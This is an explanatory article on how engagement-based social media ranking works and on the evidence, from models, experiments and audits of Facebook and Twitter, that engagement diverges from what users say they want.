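# Engagement signals and what users say they want: the evidence that they diverge

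## How engagement ranking works, and what would show that it misses what users want

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X (Twitter until 2023) shows each user. Every large platform has far more items than anyone could look at, so it has to put them in some order. The simplest is a reverse-chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms have moved to engagement-based ranking, which orders the feed mainly by how likely each user is to engage with each item. Engagement here means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or time spent watching. Platforms treat these actions as a sign of what people want to see, and researchers have tested that assumption by asking users.

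The question also interests writers outside the industry who cover artificial intelligence. They use feeds as an everyday example of a system that optimizes a stand-in for what people want, and they often cite political polarization as the harm. Normal Tech's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care*, an introduction to the subject from a newsletter on AI, suggests that recommendation algorithms may shape online experience more than any other type of AI, and mentions the charge that they stoke division. Researchers dispute that harm, so the example is weaker if it depends on polarization. But there may be separate evidence for a simpler complaint, that feeds show people things they would rather not see.

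### From candidate posts to an ordered list

X's "For You" feed is the easiest case to describe because X publishes the code behind it. According to the code's documentation (X, 2026), the system first gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from a platform-wide search for posts that match the user's past engagement. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. The documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, expanding a photo, following the author and reporting the post.

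Next the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

Actions such as blocking or reporting carry negative weights, so they lower a post's score. The system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, gives rough numbers: the system scores a few thousand candidates, keeps 50, and puts 35 in the feed. It also adjusts some scores after the sum. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%.

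Other platforms use the same template with different signals. When the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan surveyed them in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook was combining likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube was predicting watch time. No platform ranks by engagement alone. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) based *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* on a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, with seven major platforms represented. They describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and modifications. Some of those terms score the item's quality. So a study that compares "the engagement-ranked feed" with something else is comparing a whole production system,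 of which engagement prediction is the largest part.

### A small example

Suppose a platform ranks posts using only two actions, giving likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. It has two posts to rank for one user.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | (1 × 0.30) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.40 |
| A jab at a politician the user admires | 5% | 8% | (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.08) = 0.85 |

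The jab ranks first, with more than twice the photo's score. The system is working as designed, and its prediction that this user is eight times as likely to reply to the jab may be accurate, though the reply would probably be a complaint. The formula has one term for replies, so an angry reply adds as much to the score as a grateful one.

Real weights follow a similar pattern. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X's code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a new follow 4, a reply about 5 and a copied link about 20. A reply therefore counted about ten times as much as a like, as in the example. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as Narayanan noted at the time in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. *What can we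 learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reports that a like in that version counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, so a reply counted 54 times as much as a like.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a given viewer will act, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. For this reason, JOPR rejects the claim, which circulated after the August release, that one report of a post cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score at all, so a weight of 5 on replies does not mean that X considers a reply ten times as valuable as a like.

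Negative weights can also change which post ranks higher. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user named Mick, gives the August weight for tapping "not interested" as −43.2 and reports that it had reached −55.72 by early December. With X's August weights, the jab in the example still leads, by 0.425 to 0.20, but it loses that lead if the user is about half a percentage point more likely to tap "not interested" on the jab than on the photo. Whether engagement ranking favors the post that starts an argument therefore depends on weights that the company chooses and often changes.

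In this example, nobody has asked the user which post they would rather see. Perhaps they enjoy political fights and find holiday photos dull. Neither the score nor the behavior it predicts can settle that.

### Proxy and target

A proxy is the quantity that a system measures and optimizes, and the target is what that quantity should stand for. Narayanan explains that platforms need a proxy because company goals, such as advertising revenue or happy users who come back, are of little use to an algorithm choosing one post for one person at one moment. Engagement gives the algorithm feedback on every post in the feed.

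Engagement can serve as a proxy for retention, which is the company's target, or for what users themselves want from the feed. Arguments about feeds often confuse the two. Retention means whether users keep coming back to the platform, and companies measure it with figures such as the number of people active each day. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, which may be reason enough for a business that sells advertising to rank this way. But higher retention does not guarantee that users are getting what they want, because people can return every day to something they wish they used less.

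Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about what people want. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's actions, and a stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that engagement-based ranking in effect optimizes for revealed preferences, since it treats each click or reply as a wish to see that kind of post. Someone who watches forty short videos after midnight has revealed a preference for them, but may say the next morning that they would rather have slept.

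Researchers usually collect stated preferences about feeds through item-level surveys, which ask a user about one post or video, such as whether it was worth their time or whether they want to see more like it. Survey answers have flaws too, but they provide a measure of value separate from the engagement being tested.

### What a platform maximizes

Critics often say that platforms "maximize engagement", and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because the phrase can refer to decisions at any of the four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish.

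The top level consists of goals for the whole company or a large team, such as daily active users or revenue. At the second level, a team judges its work over six to twelve months by comparing users who received its new features with a holdout group that did not. The third level consists of launch tests, experiments of a week or two that help a team decide whether to release a particular change. The bottom level is the ranking formula, which uses predicted clicks and replies.

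A ranking change that increases engagement in the short term can still reduce retention. Suppose an engineer raises the weight on replies in the ranking formula. A two-week test shows more replies and more posts viewed, so the company launches the change to everyone except a holdout group. Nine months later, the holdout group is visiting more often than everyone else. The formula maximized predicted engagement and the launch test rewarded engagement, but the company's goal was retention.

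X is a real example of a gap between levels. In January 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that "our goal is to maximize unregretted user-seconds", and that negativity on the platform was increasing the time people spent there but not the time they did not regret (post reproduced in Social Media Today, 2025). Musk was stating a company-level goal and conceding that time spent is a flawed proxy for it. Yet none of the fifteen actions in X's documentation of May 2026 is an expression of regret. The closest are "not interested", mute, block and report, all of which require the user to object on the spot. Musk gave no data, so his post is evidence of little beyond what he believed about his platform.

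An audit of a finished feed tests the combined effect of all these levels, so only an experiment that varies the formula can isolate the effect of the weight on engagement.

### Three claims of divergence

The complaint that engagement misses what users want can mean at least three things, and they need different data.

The weakest claim is that engagement and value are imperfectly correlated, so that some highly engaging items are not ones users value. To show this, a researcher needs engagement data and survey answers for the same items, ideally from the same people. Mark Zuckerberg asserted something similar about Facebook in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He wrote that a post tends to draw more engagement the closer it comes to the limit of what the rules allow, including from people who later tell the company they disliked it.

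The size of the correlation is hard to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues describe the difficulty for quality scores. When a feed ranks by both engagement and quality, a post that few people will engage with is shown only if its quality score is high enough. The less engaging posts that users see will therefore have unusually high quality scores, which makes engagement and quality seem more opposed than they are across all posts. The same distortion can affect survey answers where a platform also ranks by predictions of those answers. Even a sound estimate would do little to support a case against engagement ranking, because almost no proxy tracks its target perfectly, and an imperfect one may still be the best available.

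A stronger claim is that engagement ranking falls short of a baseline, meaning that it selects items users value less than those an available alternative would select. Testing this requires showing the same people both feeds and asking the same questions about the items in each. Suppose users say they want 60% of the posts in a reverse-chronological feed, 70% of those in an engagement-ranked feed, and 80% of those in a feed ranked by predicted survey answers. Engagement ranking then beats the first baseline and falls short of the second, so a claim of shortfall means little unless the baseline is stated.

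Milli and colleagues explain why both the baseline and the questions are necessary. Many studies have found that emotional posts draw more engagement, but users choose whom to follow, and some choose emotional people. Comparing the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological feed of the same accounts controls for those choices. If the ranked feed is still angrier, the algorithm may be exploiting impulses its users would disown, or users may like the angrier posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to request them. Only asking users about each post can separate these explanations.

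The strongest claim, decline under optimization, is that pushing engagement higher makes users value what they see less. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people start optimizing the measure. Finding that users rate an engagement-ranked feed below a reverse-chronological one would not establish the claim, because the two feeds differ in many ways at once, including the age of the posts and whether the user follows the people who posted them. The natural test would randomly assign users to several strengths of engagement ranking and ask all of them to rate what they saw. If the claim is true, ratings should drop as engagement rises, at least past some point.

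Even that experiment could miss part of the effect, because creators also respond to the formula. According to Narayanan, misleading and sexualized thumbnails spread across YouTube when it ranked videos by clicks, before 2012, and the company switched to watch time. X faces the same problem with replies. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's documentation, such posts get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. Randomizing viewers does not capture this kind of change, because users in every group see posts from the same creators, who have already adapted to the formula that most people get.

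## Why engagement can rise while users get less of what they want

Engagement may not fall when a change makes the feed worse for users, even though they can close the app. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without meaning to. A host who takes the nearly empty bowl as a sign of pleasure will refill it, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

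Kleinberg and colleagues turn the comparison into a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do. They left out the profit motive on purpose, to find out how much harm a platform can do just by misreading behavior.

### A user with two selves

The model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and weighs the visit against other uses of the time. It treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers then describe a visit:

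- *p* is the pull of one more item, meaning the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next. The paper's word for this is "moreishness".
- *q* sets how long the reflective self stays interested. It is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v* is the mean value of an item to the reflective self while it is interested.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.

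A visit begins with items the reflective self wants, each worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as rolling a six takes six rolls on average. This part of the visit is therefore worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

The reflective self then wants to leave but may not be able to. With probability p, the last item has already drawn the impulsive self on to another, and that one may do the same. The visit runs on for p/(1 − p) further items on average. The reflective self gets nothing from them and loses W on each. Adding the two parts together gives:

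expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), or zero if this is negative

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility here means how much better off the reflective self is for having visited. It cannot fall below zero because the reflective self also decides whether to open the app and knows what a visit is worth on average. When the formula gives a negative number, the user stays away, so utility and session length are both zero.

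### Longer sessions, worse visits

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The reflective self wants five items on average and gains one unit from each. The platform tests changes that raise only p, such as starting the next video automatically.

| Pull of one more item (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
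| Above 5/6 | No visit | 0 | 0 |

Every step down the table except the last would look like a success in a launch test that measured session length. A platform maximizing session length would choose p = 5/6, where sessions are twice as long as at the start and the user would be just as well off without the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the value of p that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

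If the platform goes any further, the user quits. The model thus reproduces the familiar case of one of a platform's heaviest users announcing that they are deleting their account. The platform can't predict this from session length, which rises until the user leaves.

### Why session length cannot tell good changes from bad ones

Now suppose the platform instead improves its content, keeping p at zero and raising both v and q by 0.1, so that items are a little more valuable and hold the reflective self's interest for longer. Session length again rises from 5 to 10, but utility rises from 5 to 11. A platform that recorded only session length could not tell whether its users now gained 11 units from a visit or nothing.

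Most real changes probably mix the two effects, because material that grabs people's attention is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that each increase in p raises v by the same amount, starting again from v = 2 and q = 0.8. Utility then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, while sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer, up to 14.5 items, as utility falls to zero. Changes that raise engagement therefore help users up to p = 0.55 and harm them after it, and the session data doesn't show where this shift happens.

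Engagement can also be misleading when the user has no impulsive self. Suppose a user wants to learn how to fix a tap. With one set of videos, v = 3 and q = 0.5, so the user watches two on average and gains 4. With a padded set, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, so the user watches five on average and gains 2.5. The padded set gets more engagement because it takes longer to deliver what the user came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximizing engagement leaves users worse off than they could be only if the most engaging content has a stronger pull than the best content, or holds interest for longer while offering less value per item.

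They also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility when no content has much pull and all of it has roughly equal value. They liken such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. So in their model, how well engagement ranking serves users depends on the content a platform has available to show.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

A platform could learn more by counting its visitors as well as measuring their sessions. Suppose that half its users have W = 1, as before, and the other half have better things to do, with W = 1.2. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the busier users' utility falls from 2.8 to −0.8, so they stop coming. The rest stay for nine items instead of six, so average session length rises by 50% even though the platform has lost half its visitors. Companies therefore have a reason to track retention alongside engagement, even if they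 care only about users' welfare.

Interruptions can also help show whether people are scrolling out of interest or on impulse. A prompt that suggests taking a break should make little difference to someone who is still interested, but it gives someone scrolling on impulse a chance to leave. If many people leave at the prompt, the content probably encourages impulsive scrolling.

Surveys are the most direct check, but they are easy to misread. In the row of the table where p = 0.5, a session of ten items is worth nearly 7 units on average and a session of one item is worth 1, because a long session usually means that the user found plenty of interest. If the platform asked users after each session how worthwhile it was, longer sessions would get better ratings, and the platform might conclude that it should lengthen them further. Yet raising p from 0 to 0.5 has already reduced the value to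 the user by one unit, and raising it to 0.8 would reduce it by three more. Engagement and satisfaction can therefore be positively correlated even when optimizing for engagement leaves users worse off. It is more useful to check, as Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest, whether the *changes* that raise engagement tend to lower survey ratings.

### What the model takes for granted

The model simplifies how people use a feed. Every item comes from the same mix, however long the session has lasted, and the user forms no habits. The user also loses interest all at once, although Kleinberg and colleagues show that a version in which interest fades gradually produces similar behavior.

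The model is probably too optimistic in another assumption, that the impulsive self can prolong a visit but cannot start one. Many people open an app without thinking. If the user in the table opened the app on impulse when p was 0.9, the visit would bring 5 units of benefit and 9 of loss, leaving the reflective self 4 units worse off than if it had stayed away. On the other hand, the model may be too pessimistic in assuming that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user and gets nothing from the items it did not choose, since some people may enjoy losing track of time.

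Engagement in the model is also only the number of items consumed. This is closer to watch time than to the likes and replies in X's formula, so the model does not directly cover a user who replies to a post in anger.

The paper's main limitation is that it contains no data from any platform. It proves that a well-intentioned platform can make its users worse off by maximizing engagement, but it cannot show how often this happens. That depends on the real values of p, which researchers can estimate only indirectly, such as through experiments on self-control.

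### Automatic and deliberate choices

One testable part of the argument is that quick choices mislead an algorithm more than considered ones do. Psychologists call a choice automatic when a person makes it quickly, with little conscious thought, and deliberate when they make it slowly and attentively. Scrolling past a post is usually automatic, while deciding whether to accept a job is usually deliberate.

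Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues stress in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that automatic choices serve people well in most everyday situations. With enough practice in a predictable setting, automatic choices can be substantially better than deliberate ones. To show that an algorithm has learned something users do not want, a researcher therefore needs to find a kind of automatic behavior that people would reject on reflection.

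In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied favoritism toward one's own group, which earlier research had found to be stronger in snap decisions. In their first experiment, 981 people recruited online each picked four movies from a list of 42. Each movie came with a real review, but the researchers randomly assigned the reviewer a name that signaled race and gender. They told some participants that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty.

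Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group. Both rushed and unrushed participants chose movies from out-group recommenders about 18% of the time. For unrushed participants, the gap was smaller and statistically doubtful, at 1.4 points in the paper's text and 0.9 in its regression table. A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat the pattern. The gap was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for the others, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

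The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and tested both on participants whose choices they had left out of the training data. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the other ranked them about one place higher. In the second experiment, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places.

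The second pair of algorithms differed even though the choices behind them hardly did. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can pick up a bias too faint to detect in the raw data, and that it then ranks items, which can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in rank. This is plausible, but averaging can also turn a chance difference in the training data into a consistent difference in the rankings. The raw gap in the second experiment was slightly larger without the rush, so those algorithms are weak evidence that rushing caused the bias, and most of the support comes from the first experiment.

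A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. The participants were again white men, all of them rushed. When the movies appeared in random order, the own-group gap was 0.8 points. When an algorithm trained on earlier rushed choices set the order, the gap grew to 4.3 points. People tend to choose from the top of a list, so a ranking can produce the behavior that seems to justify it. If a platform trains its next model on those choices, the data will contain more favoritism than users would have shown with a random order.

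### The Facebook audit

Agan and colleagues also looked for this bias on Facebook by comparing two ranking systems. News Feed orders posts and learns from quick reactions. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions that seem more careful. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index. If automatic behavior causes the bias, News Feed should show more of it than People You May Know.

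For the main audit, 662 American Facebook users shared their screens over Zoom while interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feeds. The users rated each post from a person, rather than a company, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see), and the interviewers noted the poster's apparent race. In 436 of the interviews, they also went through the first 60 friend suggestions, and users rated how familiar each person was.

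News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher (standard error 0.21) than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. A post that a user rated one standard deviation above their average was only 1.7 places higher, so sharing the user's race was associated with about the same advantage as an extra 0.7 standard deviations of wanting to see the post. Users' own ratings barely differed between friends of their own race and other friends.

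Friend suggestions showed no such bias. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.2 places. The researchers repeated the audit with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found an own-group advantage of 1.11 places in News Feed. They found little difference in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of more than half a place.

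Users probably did not hide their real preferences from the interviewers. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 users they asked guessed it. To conceal a preference, a user would also have had to keep a running tally of their ratings by race over dozens of posts.

A more serious difficulty is that News Feed and People You May Know differ in much more than the speed of the choices they learn from. They rank different things for different purposes, and Facebook does not disclose everything that goes into either. The audit also compares posts that users equally want to see but friend suggestions that are equally familiar, and a person may know a former boss very well without wanting them as a friend. Closeness could also contribute to the gap in News Feed. The gap remained when the researchers set family members aside, but same-race friends may still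 be closer friends on average, and Facebook may rank posts by closeness. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not cleanly isolate automatic behavior, so the result is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it.

The participants were also unrepresentative of Facebook users, with an average age of 27 and about two-thirds of them women, although weighting the sample to resemble the American population gave similar results. The direction of the bias may also differ on other platforms. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that ranking by *stated* preference risked narrowing people's feeds to their own political side.

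The audit supports the claim of imperfect correlation. News Feed's order departs from users' own ratings in a consistent direction that they did not ask for. The modest link between ratings and rank is weak evidence on its own, because Facebook had already selected these 60 posts from a larger pool. No one rated an alternative feed, so the audit cannot show that users would have been happier with one.

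### Inferring reflective value from behavior

If some actions are more automatic than others, a platform might be able to separate impulse from considered preference without surveying everyone. Agan and colleagues propose comparing a more automatic action, such as pausing over a post, with a less automatic one, such as sharing it after reading it through. Posts that do well only on the more automatic measure would be suspect, and the algorithm could lower their scores.

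In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look instead at when people come back. They assume that each visit temporarily raises the chance of another, and that this boost fades quickly when it comes from impulsive appeal and slowly when it comes from real value. In their simulations, about 2% of the impulsive boost remains one unit of time after a visit, compared with 37% of the boost from value. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that a platform with enough data on the timing of visits could work out how much each kind of appeal matters to a user. It could then rank items by value alone.

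The method worked on simulated users. Ranking by estimated value gave them as much utility as the simulation allowed, while ranking by engagement gave them only around half as much once impulse and value even slightly opposed each other. But Agarwal and colleagues generated these users from the same model that their method assumes, so the test shows that the mathematics works, not that people behave this way. When they made both boosts fade at the same speed, the method could no longer separate them. Long-lasting habits could cause the same problem on a real platform, and the model leaves out long-term addiction. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against just maximizing daily active users, because a platform could do that with content that is impulsively appealing enough to keep bringing people back.

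Another approach, in *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024), combines choices with ratings. It assumes that each item has some lasting value and some temptation, and that people give more weight to value when they rate an item than when they choose one. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for value and 2 for temptation, while a cat clip scores 3 and 6. A user who weights value at 25% and temptation at 75% when choosing will pick the clip, by 5.25 to 3.5. If the same user reverses those weights when rating, they will prefer the documentary, by 6.5 to 3.75. Adding the clip to the list has therefore made this user worse off, even though they chose it freely.

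Recommending only the most valuable items does not solve the problem, because people may not choose them. One author once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. The proposed system therefore also accounts for what users would do if they left. It did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings in simulations and in a test that combined real movie ratings with simulated choices. Anwar and colleagues expect it to suit services like YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

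In their simulations, ranking by clicks can beat ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform are, on average, more tempting and less valuable than the items on it. For example, a user who would otherwise be gambling online benefits more from a cat video that keeps them watching than from a more valuable lecture that they close.

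## The 2023 Twitter audit that asked users about each post

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a reverse-chronological baseline. Twitter let users switch to the reverse-chronological feed, so the baseline was a feed they could actually choose. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten posts in each feed and asked questions about every post, including whether the participant wanted to see more like it. The final version of the study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

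### How the audit worked

The participants were 806 American adults from CloudResearch Connect, a website where people do tasks for pay. All of them said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the top of their engagement-ranked feed while covering the page so they could not read the posts in advance. At the same time, the researchers requested the newest posts from the accounts the person followed. The researchers left out advertisements and private posts.

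Participants then took a survey that lasted about half an hour and paid $10. It mixed posts from the two feeds in random order, without marking which feed each came from. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds, and the survey showed these only once.

For every post, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how strongly the post made them feel each emotion. If they judged that the post was about a political or social issue, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right and reported whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side. If the post leaned left or right, they also judged whether it expressed hostility towards the opposite side. Out-group animosity in the study's main results therefore means hostility towards the side opposed to the author's, whichever side the reader is on.

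The last question was whether participants wanted "to be shown tweets like" this one when using Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

People could take part once in each of four rounds, and 447 took part in more than one. After discarding responses that failed attention checks, Milli and colleagues had 1,730 pairs of feeds. They had aimed for 2,000, but their budget ran out.

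The researchers had also publicly registered their hypotheses, 26 outcomes and method of analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick out striking comparisons afterwards. They predicted that the engagement feed would be more emotional, partisan and hostile, but made no prediction about which feed's posts users would prefer.

### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Milli and colleagues report their main results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread. For preference, they averaged each participant's answers about the reverse-chronological feed and calculated the SD of those averages across participants. One SD was about 0.36 points on the scale from −1 to 1.

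An effect of +0.06 SD is a rise of about 0.02 points, equivalent to two posts in every hundred moving from "indifferent" to "yes". An effect of −0.18 SD is a fall of 0.065 points, equivalent to six or seven posts in every hundred dropping one step.

The choice of unit affects how large these numbers look, because averages over ten posts vary less than single answers do. Single answers in the study had a spread of about 0.72 points, and measured against that spread, the two effects would be +0.03 and −0.09.

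### Angrier and more partisan posts

The engagement feed differed most from the baseline in anger. Authors' expressed anger was 0.47 SD higher, and 26% of posts expressed any anger, compared with 18% in the baseline. Among political posts, the share was 62% versus 52%, an effect of 0.75 SD. Sadness and anxiety were each a little over 0.2 SD higher, while expressed happiness hardly differed.

Partisanship, meaning a post's distance from the political center, was 0.24 SD higher in the engagement feed. Out-group animosity was also 0.24 SD higher, rising from 8.5% of all posts to 11.6%. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, so the algorithm mostly changed which political posts users saw.

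Participants also felt angrier when reading posts from the engagement feed, by 0.27 SD. They felt slightly sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier, by 0.12 SD. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety, because they thought a company testing its feed for retention would favor posts that left people in a good mood. Participants also reported feeling worse about the opposing political side after reading posts from the engagement feed, by 0.17 SD, but they answered just after reading each post, so this isn't evidence of a lasting change in attitude.

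Readers may misjudge how angry a stranger is, especially a political opponent. As a check, Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label the same posts. Its labels showed a similar pattern, with an even larger gap in anger among political posts. GPT-4 could read only the text, so it missed anything that depended on a picture or a link.

An independent audit from the same period supports the results on content. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared what French volunteers saw on their screens with everything that the accounts they followed had published. About 2.2% of the published posts were toxic, meaning they contained insults, threats or obscenities. The toxic share of the volunteers' feeds was 48.7% higher, or about 3.3%. Negative posts also gained some visibility, and neutral posts lost some.

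Bouchaud and colleagues restricted this comparison to followed accounts, so recommendations from strangers cannot explain the extra toxicity. Across Twitter, toxic posts drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other posts, which is consistent with engagement prediction favoring them. But posts with the very highest reply rates almost disappeared from the feeds, so the system did not simply promote whatever drew the most replies.

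The volunteers joined after hearing about the project through the press, radio or advertising, and they used Twitter on a computer. They may therefore differ from most users. Bouchaud and colleagues also did not ask them which posts they wanted, so the evidence on that question comes from the American study alone.

### Which posts people wanted

Participants slightly preferred the posts in the engagement feed overall, by 0.06 SD. Among political posts, they preferred those in the reverse-chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. The shares of each answer show how modest both differences were:

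| "Want to see posts like this?" | All posts, reverse-chronological | All posts, engagement | Political posts, reverse-chronological | Political posts, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The −0.18 compares political posts in the engagement feed with political posts in the reverse-chronological feed. Some summaries misreport it as a finding that users like political posts less than other posts. In the reverse-chronological feed, participants wanted political posts nearly as often as posts in general. The gap was wider in the engagement feed, but participants still wanted more than half of the political posts there.

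The table implies a gap of about 0.10 points for political posts, larger than the headline estimate of 0.065. This is probably because the table counts every post equally, while the estimate counts every participant equally and leaves out people who did not have a political post in both feeds. If so, the gap may be larger for people who see a lot of politics.

The engagement feed came out ahead overall, so it must also have done better than the baseline on non-political posts. Judging from the study's other figures, about a quarter of the posts were political. If so, the engagement feed's advantage on non-political posts, calculated from the table, was roughly 0.06 points.

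Across all posts, users' survey answers favored the engagement-ranked feed over the reverse-chronological baseline by a very small margin. Milli and colleagues find the small size notable because Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. They conclude that the algorithm served users' revealed preferences better than their stated ones. But time spent and survey answers both favored the ranked feed overall, and the sizes of the two gains can't be compared because the measures have no common unit. The conflict between stated and revealed preferences is clearer for political posts.

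The study also supports, but only indirectly, the weakest claim, that users do not value some highly engaging items. Participants did not want 13% of the posts the algorithm had placed in their top ten, and were indifferent to another 22%. Milli and colleagues did not record whether each participant would have clicked on or replied to these posts, so they could not calculate how closely a person's engagement matches their answers.

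### What else could explain the political gap

The result for political posts is harder to interpret than the result for the whole feed, because participants sorted the posts into political and non-political after the algorithm had chosen them. Suppose a reverse-chronological feed contains two political posts that a user wants (rated 1) and two celebrity posts that they do not want. The algorithm replaces the celebrity posts with two more political posts that the user is indifferent to (rated 0). The average rating of the political posts falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the feed has improved.

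This pattern cannot explain much of the gap, because the number of political posts was similar in both feeds. But the algorithm could also have influenced how participants sorted the posts. A participant might label an angry complaint about a football referee as a post about a social issue, and a calm post about the same match as sport. Angry posts would then be more likely to count as political, and the engagement feed had more of them.

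The feeds also differed in who wrote the posts. News organizations post often, so they appear often in a feed that shows the newest posts first. Reuters and *The New York Times* each appeared more than 500 times in the reverse-chronological feeds, while the *Times* appeared 135 times in the engagement feeds. Participants may have preferred news reports to commentary on the news.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data to find out which accounts gained from the algorithm. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many people saw each account in each feed. The accounts that lost the most exposure were mostly news outlets, and many of those that gained were provocateurs or influencers. Accounts gained exposure if more of their posts stirred up conflict, but lost it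 if more of their posts were political, once the analysis controlled for the other factors.

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter less than four months before, gained the most from the engagement feed. In the matched sample, his posts reached 94 of the 376 participants through the reverse-chronological feed and 179 through the engagement feed. In the full sample, they took up 1,387 places in the engagement feeds, or about one in twelve, compared with 151 in the baseline. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's posts. Musk denied it, but Milli and colleagues interpret their data as a sign that his posts were abnormally amplified.

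Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted also gained exposure. Efstratiou and colleagues found no remaining advantage for right-leaning accounts after controlling for his attention and the accounts' verification status and posting style. This is a correlation, and the measure of conflict came from a language model whose labels matched a human reader's only moderately well.

The reanalysis affects how to interpret users' answers, although it did not re-examine what they wanted. If Twitter deliberately boosted posts by its owner, Elon Musk, some of the unwanted political posts may have been in the feed for reasons other than predicted engagement. The data are public, so researchers could recalculate the preference gap without Musk's posts.

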